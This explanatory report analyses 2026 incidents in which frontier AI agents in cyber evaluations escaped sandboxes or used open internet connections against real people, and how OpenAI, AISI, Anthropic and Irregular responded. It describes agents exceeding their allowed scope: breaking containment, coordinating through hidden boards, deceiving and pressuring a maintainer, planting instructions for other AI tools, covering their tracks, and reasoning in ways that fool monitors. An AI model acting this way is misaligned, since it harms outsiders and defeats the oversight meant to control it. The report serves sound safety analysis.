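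The investigation's scope was narrow because OpenAI defined the incident as the week of 7 to 13 July. This left out all the warnings in May and June and the decision to let the evaluation continue. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted the kind of access that the US transport safety board has after a crash. METR had asked AI companies to log incidents of this kind and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

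### The August pause

On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere in the company. It also cut off outbound network access for the research sandboxes and later removed Artifactory from them. By 23 July it had reported that all jobs using the research model's family were shut down, but it found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July. ExploitGym stayed blocked, and even lower-risk cyber evaluations did not resume automatically.

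OpenAI then reviewed its research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first, so the research most relevant to the incident was delayed less than the rest.

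Monitoring became compulsory for all evaluations and reinforcement learning that involved tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies a lot between jobs.

The new monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the job. This reverses the default on 27 June, when the run continued because nobody had established that it needed to stop. In July the agents took nearly 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face server to administrator control over several groups of servers. A response within an hour could have prevented most of that, though perhaps not the first intrusion.

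A rule like this can also stop good evaluations. A harmless alert that takes 40 minutes to understand will interrupt a run, and alerts are likely to take longer to understand in more complicated tests. How disruptive this is depends on how often the monitors are wrong. OpenAI's July and August posts don't include a false-alarm rate or the number of interrupted runs.

### A second escape and an offline environment

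Despite the August measures, another internal research model escaped a restricted training environment on 20 September through a gap in its network filtering. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch also failed. OpenAI stopped both training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that aviation and nuclear power use. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that AI developers can yet make them as rigorous as those industries do.

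Frontier training now has no live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI announces three-stage safeguards for AI in development* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, describes how a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. A central system can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That removes most of the delay between deciding to stop a run and stopping it, but a person or program still has to give the order, and a faster shutdown would have made no difference on 27 June.

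OpenAI also has its strongest models continually attack the containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that agents in this red teaming escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been separate. The July agents did similar things, but this time OpenAI had asked for the attacks and could fix the weaknesses before training resumed. Red-team agents may still miss a route that a more capable model in training will find. Models in training may also attempt things the red-team agents were never asked to try.

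Running ExploitGym offline probably limits the evaluation only slightly, since its agents were meant to attack software inside the test. It would be a greater limitation for an evaluation of how a model searches the web or deals with live services.

A model now has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's own staff, and again before release. The reviews matter most for models like the one in the July tests. OpenAI never meant to sell that model, so testing only before release would have skipped it.

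### Returning a model to use in stages

OpenAI had already tried a staged return with a model built to work alone for long periods. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the benchmark's instructions were to post them on the public site GitHub. After an hour of trying, the model found a weakness in its sandbox and posted them on GitHub. In another case, it disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner. OpenAI paused internal access to the model.

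Before restoring limited access, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions. It also built a monitor that follows sequences of actions, because a harmful plan can be made up of steps that each look harmless. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue after a false alarm. OpenAI calls the first version of these safeguards "deliberately conservative" and has since tuned them to interrupt users less.

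The argument for this approach is that real use reveals failures that evaluations miss, while limited access keeps the damage small. The GitHub case fits this argument well, because OpenAI's existing tests had not covered the behaviour and the worst result was an unauthorised post that OpenAI soon closed. By 20 July, several weeks after staff got the model back, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. A permanent shutdown would also have prevented the harm, but OpenAI would not have learned whether its repairs worked.

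There is less evidence that the safeguards improved. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new system caught considerably more of the bad actions than the old one. OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low-severity. In one, the model ran a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, which failed only because it timed out. In another, it tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines. An outside reviewer might have rated these as more severe. The model also doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in a replay, so a replay with no bad actions may be due to chance.

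The post gives no figures for false alarms, interruptions or lost working time, so the tuning is hard to assess. Suppose staff run 1,000 sessions and the model does something seriously wrong in ten. Before tuning, the monitor interrupts 109 sessions, including nine of the ten bad ones. After tuning, it interrupts 39. If those still include nine bad sessions, false alarms have fallen from 100 to 30 and the monitor misses no more problems than before. But if they include only five, users see the same drop in interruptions while missed problems have risen from one to five. A company needs to count both false alarms and missed problems before it can say that it has reduced interruptions "without weakening the safeguards", as OpenAI puts it.

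Missed problems trigger no alert, so counting them takes deliberate work. Auditing ordinary sessions helps, as does simulating attacks that the monitor should catch. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes both as part of the company's current monitoring programme, along with tests on recordings of earlier incidents.

Resuming an evaluation without these steps proves little, as the restart on 7 July shows. OpenAI repaired the known flaws and resumed the same kind of evaluation two days after taking the damaged system offline. It had not put chain-of-thought monitors on the runs, and nobody had shown that the agents would now stay isolated from one another. A small trial with a few closely watched agents might have exposed the new message board while only a few agents were using it.

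### Whether the limits are too weak or too costly

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave OpenAI credit for pausing the long-running model but rejected the idea that fixing failures one by one leads to safety. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* argues that a company that keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb", because the patches leave the underlying cause in place. OpenAI can answer that it also changed how it trains its models. But the September escape came after two months of repairs, which suggests that Mowshowitz is at least right that a run of fixes deserves little confidence.

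Mowshowitz pointed out that during the August pause OpenAI had slowed work on models beyond the one behind the attack. Either the misbehaviour was more widespread, or OpenAI had not rolled its other models back to versions from before they could have learned from the message board. The technical report that followed shows that the problem affected more than one model. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory.

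Others doubt that AI companies have the right skills to contain their models. Rosenquist (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI*, argues that technical brilliance does not replace experience in running cybersecurity. The ignored warnings are stronger evidence for this than the technical flaws, because even a very good security team can miss an unknown flaw. In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the break-in when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their AI systems.

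California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). In its technical report, OpenAI instead blames a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. That description is reasonable for May but much less convincing for 7 July, when OpenAI restarted the evaluations after its own responders had traced a message board and a compromised server to them.

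The argument that the restrictions held back too much research rests largely on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI wrote in August of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure for the money or staff time. The known losses are the two-week pause in August, the eleven days in September, the extra computing for monitors and a delay of unstated length to the largest training run. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as "roon" and thought it a good sign for safety that the company had withdrawn a popular internal system even though this slowed its own work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "a good time to slow down".

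A restriction is counterproductive for safety if it prevents testing, but not if it only slows development. OpenAI needs cyber evaluations to decide what safeguards a model requires, so a long block on them could leave it developing models without knowing their abilities. That did not happen in the first weeks. On 7 August, with ExploitGym still off, OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have a critical level of cyber ability, and tightened its monitoring of Astra as a result.

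The September pause is a harder case because it stopped evaluations of the most capable models along with their training. A narrower pause would have let some tests continue. But a kill switch had just failed, so OpenAI could not be sure it could stop a test that went wrong.

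## The UK AI Security Institute's cyber test of July 2026

AISI chose to give the agents in its cyber test internet access from the start, whereas OpenAI's agents, earlier the same month, had to break out of a sandbox to reach the internet. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, some of the agents in AISI's test used their access to target people and organisations that had no part in it.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the exercise as a comparison of a new cyber range with one AISI already used. Cyber ranges are simulated computer networks for practising or measuring attacks. AISI made 122 runs with seven models. In each run, an agent had to solve a challenge inside a range, such as finding a protected piece of data. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

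### Why the connection was open and the filters were off

AISI left the connection open because a real attacker would have one and because the agents needed some tools that were not in the sandbox.

AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which filter out dangerous cyber work, so that a blocked request would not count as a lack of ability. Anthropic and OpenAI allowed this because they trust AISI as a testing partner. AISI says both choices were common practice among evaluators.

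Turning off the filters and running the test without network sandboxing each made the other riskier. A filter that blocks attack code may block it whether the target is a practice network or a real company, so turning it off also removes some protection for outsiders. The software developer Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had no network sandboxing in this test, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents without filters had attacked real targets. AISI used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

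The models still had their alignment training, which is meant to make them act as their developer intends and respect the limits they are given. It had not been clear to AISI that such models also needed explicit rules about the internet. Because the filters were off and the network was open, keeping the agents within scope depended mainly on their own judgement.

### What the agents did

AISI counted 19 out-of-scope actions in ten runs. It traced 17 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two to one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs went out of scope.

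| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share of runs | Actions | Actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 | 0.06 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 | 0.16 |

The share of runs is a better guide than the number of actions, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Even the shares are uncertain with so few runs. The 95 per cent interval (Wilson's method) is about 11 to 35 per cent for Mythos 5 and 0.5 to 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten of the 78 runs went wrong, and if the two models were equally prone to this behaviour, Mythos 5 would have had nine or more of those ten only about 2 per cent of the time. The models probably differ, but it is unclear by how much.

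The calculation also wrongly assumes that the runs were independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. One bad run could therefore make another more likely.

The other five models stayed in scope in every run, but this is weak evidence that they are safer. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that went out of scope as often as Mythos 5 would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of staying in scope for nine runs.

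In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent apparently mistook a real open-source project for part of its task and tried to get malicious code into it. The agent created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer and sent deceptive messages and files to real people. It also planted hidden instructions for other people's AI coding tools. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

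GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with outside online services and used them to make its attack tools reachable from the public internet, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Four Mythos 5 runs did something similar. GPT-5.6 Sol did not try to deceive a maintainer.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that this depended on people being careful. SC Media names Sinan Can Demir as the person who warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. The agent then used a second account to try to discredit him. According to the technical report, which Willison excerpts, a suspicious user tested the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment. Someone less careful might have opened the code on an ordinary computer.

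The open connection may also have made the test a worse measure of ability. None of the Mythos 5 runs with out-of-scope actions solved the challenge, according to a reader's comment summarising the technical report under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Some agents ran out of tokens, the units of text used to limit how long a model can work. An agent that uses tokens on an unrelated project has fewer left for the range, so a fifth of the Mythos 5 runs may understate what the model can do. Agents may instead have turned to outsiders only after they got stuck. Either way, a score that mixes these runs with the others is hard to interpret, and the shared notes on GitHub make it harder.

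### What AISI thinks went wrong

In some runs, an error in the task prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going out of scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more "creative" solutions, which fits OpenAI's experience with the unsolved tasks in ExploitGym. But some agents went out of scope even though they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so fixing the prompt would have helped but not removed the problem.

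AISI's instructions also did not forbid the agents to use the open internet against outsiders or to trick them. A human penetration tester would normally get a written scope before starting. Writing one for an agent takes almost no effort, and it could reduce measured ability only if the task required the forbidden actions, which this one did not.

AISI had not designed its general security monitoring to follow an evaluation as it ran. The monitoring raised an alert on the morning of 28 July because data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The out-of-scope activity had started on 25 July. An agent that targeted outsiders without using Tor might not have set off the alert. AISI found the full set of cases only by going back through the transcripts.

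AISI began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, then stopped all related evaluations and isolated the machines within an hour. It also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. OpenAI's on-call staff had also received a warning they could act on, but they let the suspicious run continue on 27 June.

AISI's most important admission is that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Some of the evidence for revisiting it came from AISI's own work. On 21 July, four days before the first out-of-scope action, AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating usually means reaching the answer by a route the tester did not intend. In a closed range, this makes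 the agent's score unreliable, but with an open internet connection, some unintended routes go through other people's systems.

The OpenAI break-in was also public by 23 July. AISI may have thought it had little to learn from that case, because OpenAI's problem looked like a failed sandbox and AISI's sandbox was sound. Its recent research had also focused on containment. In March it released a benchmark that tests whether agents can escape their sandboxes, and in April it described how a sandboxed agent worked out which organisation was running it. The July agents, however, did their damage through a connection AISI had approved.

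Two or four days is little time to change a test programme. A rule to reopen the internet decision for each new model would have depended less on someone noticing the news in time.

### Open, filtered or no internet

AISI promised to make three changes before resuming its highest-risk cyber evaluations: tighten control of internet access, add live monitoring, and reassess how it designs evaluations. Internet access is no longer the default for cyber tests and now needs a positive justification. AISI also said it was building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges to keep some of the realism of an open connection. Such controls can, for example, allow downloads from chosen sites and block everything else.

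Testers have roughly four options, and each suits a different question.

| Connection | What the test can measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open | What the model can do with everything a real attacker can reach | Protection for outsiders depends on the model's restraint and on quick detection |
| Filtered | What the model can do with the sites and services the testers allow | Testers may block something the model needs, or allow something it can misuse |
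| None, with tools copied in | What the model can do on a self-contained task | Cannot cover tasks that depend on live services |
| Simulated | What the model would try to do to outsiders | The model may recognise the simulation and behave differently |

The July test probably did not need unrestricted internet access. The target was inside a simulated network, so the agents had no legitimate target on the real internet and needed the connection mainly to get tools. The worst actions all involved sending something out, such as posting code, opening accounts or emailing people. A filter that allowed downloads and blocked those actions would have interfered little with the test.

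Filters are harder to get right in practice. GitHub hosts many of the tools an agent might legitimately need, but it also hosts the accounts and discussions that the Mythos 5 agent abused. Even a store that only supplies packages can be misused, as OpenAI found. Testers can avoid both problems by copying the tools in beforehand, but they have to guess which tools an agent will need, and a very capable model may try to use one they didn't think of.

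An open internet connection is easier to justify for a test that can only be run online, such as a test of how well an agent finds information about real organisations. Even then, the testers could begin with a few closely watched runs instead of dozens.

If only the evaluators have to justify their case, decisions will tend to drift towards refusal, because missed findings are less visible than harm. AISI could give both sides some evidence by running the same ten tasks with filtered access and with closely supervised open access. Similar scores would suggest that the filter was hiding little. A large gap would show how much the evaluators were missing because of the restriction, though ten tasks could easily fail to reveal a small one.

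### Whether rules and monitors would have been enough

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) concludes that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. In the paper, AISI's researchers tested something close to the idea that a clear instruction can reliably keep agents in scope, which would allow testers to leave the connection open.

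*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) is the technical paper behind that post. The researchers cut off the transcript of the most serious run just before the agent submitted its malicious code. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's record of its work with a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, then let Mythos 5 carry on. A simulator with no internet access made up the replies to the model's actions.

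After about four edits, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. After the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

An explicit prohibition therefore cut the rate of out-of-scope behaviour from 100 to 12 per cent, which is still too high for a test that can reach real people. At that rate, about one of the nine Mythos 5 runs that went out of scope in July would still have done so. This is only an illustration, because the experiment replayed a single run and put the prohibition in a summary. A model might take it more seriously in the original instructions.

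Six of the seven models in this comparison, not only Mythos 5, often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would hurt real people. For some, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended on how the researchers worded the question. The seventh model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack, but the researchers suspect this was partly because it noticed it might be in an alignment test.

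The models' reasoning also matters for live monitoring, because monitors often read it for signs of trouble. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which it attacked contained explicit reasoning about harm. Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files.

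Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and point out that it can mislead a monitor as well as the model. If an agent writes that its target is part of the exercise, a monitor that trusts the reasoning may let the attack through. Anthropic concluded that, for this reason, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate testing incident. The problem may be getting worse. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

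A monitor for a cyber range can avoid part of this problem by checking where an agent's traffic goes. If the written rules put creating an account on a public website out of scope, the monitor can block that action without having to settle whether the agent is confused or dishonest. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made the related point that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

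The transcripts contained details of real people and working attacks, so AISI and Anthropic let only a small number of researchers at each organisation see the originals and gave a larger group redacted copies. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review, which allows a check on AISI's account without making the attacks public.

### What the repair cost

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. On 1 October it announced that it had made the three promised changes, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its evaluation activity that week. The interruption lasted about nine weeks and occupied several of its teams. AISI described the work as a first phase, and "most" implies that some evaluations were still paused.

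Nine weeks is a long time for a tester of new models. OpenAI reached its worrying conclusion about Astra's cyber ability early in that period. An outside check on that conclusion would have been valuable, but for most of the next two months AISI could not use its riskiest tests to provide one.

AISI kept studying the model. On 28 September it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The simulations hurt nobody and needed no internet connection, but they were a less certain guide to real behaviour because Astra often recognised them as simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replay of the July incident for that reason, but included it among the eight models in a broader set of 100 simulated scenarios. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence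 even if the model says it knows the setting is fake. Mythos 5 had wrongly taken its setting to be fake in July, and some models also say they are in a fake setting during ordinary use.

By December, AISI was again publishing results from demanding cyber tests. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat AISI's hardest range to date. If AISI ran these tests under the new controls, as the dates suggest, the controls did not stop it from finding a very high level of ability. If the models had failed, AISI would have had to ask whether the missing connection had caused the failure.

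AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, which should catch errors like the one in the July prompt. But the hardest range, Zero Energy, is a hardened network with no planted attack path (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Testers therefore have no intended route to check, and nobody could be sure the range was solvable until a model succeeded. Tests like this are the most informative about the strongest models, but if AISI is right about near-impossible tasks, they are also the most likely to make an agent look for a way around them. They therefore need the tightest network controls, whatever the prompt tells the agent.

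In October, US agencies led by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency published similar guidance on securing the sandboxes used for model tests, according to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026). The guidance is voluntary, so evaluators can still leave their connections open by default.

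## The misconfigured Irregular test and Anthropic's pause

AISI had decided to give its agents internet access. Agents at Irregular, an Israeli company that AI developers hire to test their models' hacking abilities, also had it, but Irregular and its customers say this was unintended. In the first seven months of 2026, models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used the connection to break into real organisations' systems while working on capture-the-flag tasks in simulated networks. Anthropic and OpenAI both say their models had been told there was no internet access.

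### How a made-up company led to a real one

One of Irregular's tests measures whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. The model has to survey the company's systems, find private keys, get into a production database and avoid detection. Irregular invents a name for the company and normally checks that nobody is using it. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the check missed a little-known real domain with the same name.

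Irregular gave the models the internal addresses of the simulated company, and most runs stayed there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 left the simulation in four runs. In the one Anthropic studied most closely, the model attacked the simulated target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found the real company's website. It recognised that the website was real but assumed it was part of the exercise because the name matched and the site was reachable. It downloaded users' records, read their chat histories and deleted an account.

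The name explains only that incident. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 read a fictional document telling new employees to install a package that did not exist on PyPI, Python's public package registry. Mythos 5 published a malicious package there under that name, and 15 real systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a security company's database. In a third test, an internal research model could not reach its target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

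The earliest known case, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally disconnected its target from the simulated network, which made the task impossible. It tried to abort, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its own test software. The model tried to give up seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into an outsider's machine. A working abort command would probably have ended the run before the model harmed anyone.

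### Who was supposed to close the connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) cites both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a misconfiguration as causes. A misconfiguration would mean that both companies wanted an isolated test and somebody set it up wrongly. But if the companies had different ideas of what the test was, the connection would have been open even if each had done its own part correctly.

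OpenAI (2026) describes a misconfiguration in tests "intended to be isolated from the internet". Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a similar account in November (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*). He said that the isolation controls had not been configured and that Irregular fixed this the same day, and he cited time pressure. But a source quoted in Sabin's (2026) *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* says the developers and Irregular had never fully agreed on procedures for these "typically internet-enabled" tests. If the source is right, Anthropic was giving its models false information about an internet connection that Irregular often left open.

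Anthropic concedes that either company could have caught the problem by checking every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the runs, or reading more transcripts afterwards. It says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is sensible, but it leaves open who was supposed to do the checks. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic who, if anyone, had been responsible for reviewing the network logs, and complained that its reply of 24 August did not address the question.

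The companies also differ on how much went wrong. Irregular traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", while Anthropic describes four incidents in four different challenges. The two accounts are consistent only if the single issue is the open connection. If Irregular had picked a better company name, that would have prevented only one of Anthropic's four incidents.

They also disagree about the models. Irregular sees nothing notable in their behaviour, since the real website was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. OpenAI says its model mistook a real website for part of the simulation. Anthropic said much the same in July, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had decided that it should not have relied on the models' stated beliefs. Mythos 5 had treated only about 1 per cent of what it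 saw during the run as evidence of a real system. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to separate copies of the model, one piece at a time, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that a single faulty test environment was a problem of managing suppliers, not of four companies losing control of their models. This correctly explains how the models got out, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising a real company while Google's Gemini, according to Sabin, stopped.

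### Months without detection

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | The early Opus 4.6 breaks into an outsider's machine |
| April | The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic would disclose in July |
| May | Gemini gets into three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review its transcripts and stops all cyber evaluations |
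| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses the three incidents |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces that cyber evaluations have resumed |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
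| 18 September | Google confirms its three incidents |

Anthropic found the three incidents within two days of starting to look, but the earliest was by then about three months old. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything either. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic had been monitoring some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

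The July review covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents in six runs. It missed the January incident because the search for runs with possible internet access had left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while gathering records for METR's inquiry. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking, and found no further incident as serious as those four. Casar had asked in August which period, models and types of test the 141,006 runs covered, which was the right question because a search misses any incident in the transcripts it leaves out.

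Outsiders learned the extent of the problem slowly. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. On 7 August, after Meta became the third developer to confirm an incident, Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected, according to Martin (2026) in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Google confirmed an incident six weeks later. A contractor has good reason to let its customers speak first, but doing so here made one fault look for weeks like a series of unrelated escapes.

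### What a sample of logs can find

Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. A set of tests involves thousands of simulations, and Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete it.

Suppose the rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, so *p* = 0.0001, and a reviewer always recognises an incident. The chance that *n* randomly chosen logs include at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

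- For 100 logs, it is 1 − 0.9999^100, or about 1 per cent.
- For 30,000 logs, it is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or about 95 per cent.

A team that reads 100 logs and finds nothing has therefore learned almost nothing about incidents this rare. Reading 30,000 would be far more informative, but at ten minutes each it would take 5,000 hours, or about 70 people working around the clock for 72 hours. Even ten minutes is optimistic, because each of the Claude runs that went wrong lasted 10 to 34 hours, and some contained around 2,000 actions. If reviewers recognised only half the incidents, the chance of finding at least one in 30,000 logs would fall to 78 per cent.

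The same rate is less reassuring to a potential victim, because a set of 5,000 simulations would have a 39 per cent chance of producing at least one incident. A contractor that runs many such sets should expect some incidents.

In a test that is supposed to be offline, any connection to a public address is a fault. A program can check every run for such connections without judging the hacking, which is a better way to find a rare fault than reading logs at random. The first stage of Anthropic's larger search worked roughly this way. It looked for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent of the total, for Claude to read.

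Testing the connection before the first run takes even less effort. The harm was rare, but the connection was presumably open in many runs where the model never used it, so the testers could have found it without waiting for an incident. The test has to cover more than the machine the model starts on, because Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found inside the exercise.

During a test, a monitor has to distinguish permitted hacking from forbidden hacking. Irregular says most existing tools can't do this and flag much of the legitimate work. Anthropic's results support this. The filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, but they also flagged many actions the models took before reaching the internet, so the test would have been unusable with the filters on.

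A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor, as Järviniemi and colleagues pointed out. One monitor that Anthropic runs after the fact flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it saw the model's reasoning, but about half with the reasoning removed. Yet the same monitor caught the internal research model only because that model's reasoning mentioned the harm. To catch both kinds of case, a tester needs to run the monitor with and without the reasoning.

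### The pause and the restart

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It soon resumed internal tests of unreleased models but kept external tests paused for longer. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which it trains unreleased models. A company spokesperson said in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the training pauses were meant to allow time to deploy live monitoring and harden the sandboxes.

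Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three measures the company took before resuming its internal cyber evaluations. It built a live classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it stops the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations for escapes and moved its high-risk cyber tests to stronger sandboxes.

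The search found no case in which a model had broken through a sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to damage outside the sandbox. Anthropic was still fixing the misconfigurations when it announced the restart on 31 August.

In September, Anthropic reported that the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. However, it had built them with those incidents in mind and, like OpenAI in August, gave no false-alarm rate.

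### What Anthropic asks of outside testers

Anthropic at first asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, but by September it was calling them requirements. They apply in full to cyber tests that partners run with their own software or sandboxes, and Anthropic says it follows them itself.

| Rule | What it would have addressed in the Irregular tests |
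|---|---|
| Use a hardened sandbox with no internet by default, allow a connection only to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation | Neither company had noticed the open connection |
| Have the tested model try to escape first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox | A model could find routes that a simple check would miss |
| Confirm that the task can be solved | Models that could not reach or beat their targets looked elsewhere |
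| State in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope | The prompts set no limit on where to look for the flag |
| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end any run that leaves the scope | Anthropic found the incidents weeks or months later |

Under the rule on scope, testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if the sandbox fails, whereas a false claim about the environment may lead the model to take whatever it finds online to be part of the simulation.

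Anthropic's experiments support writing down the scope, but not relying on it. Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 run with a domain registration record showing that the target was a years-old business. The record made almost no difference, and the model still acted against the site about two-thirds of the time. A banner on the site forbidding access cut the rate from 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

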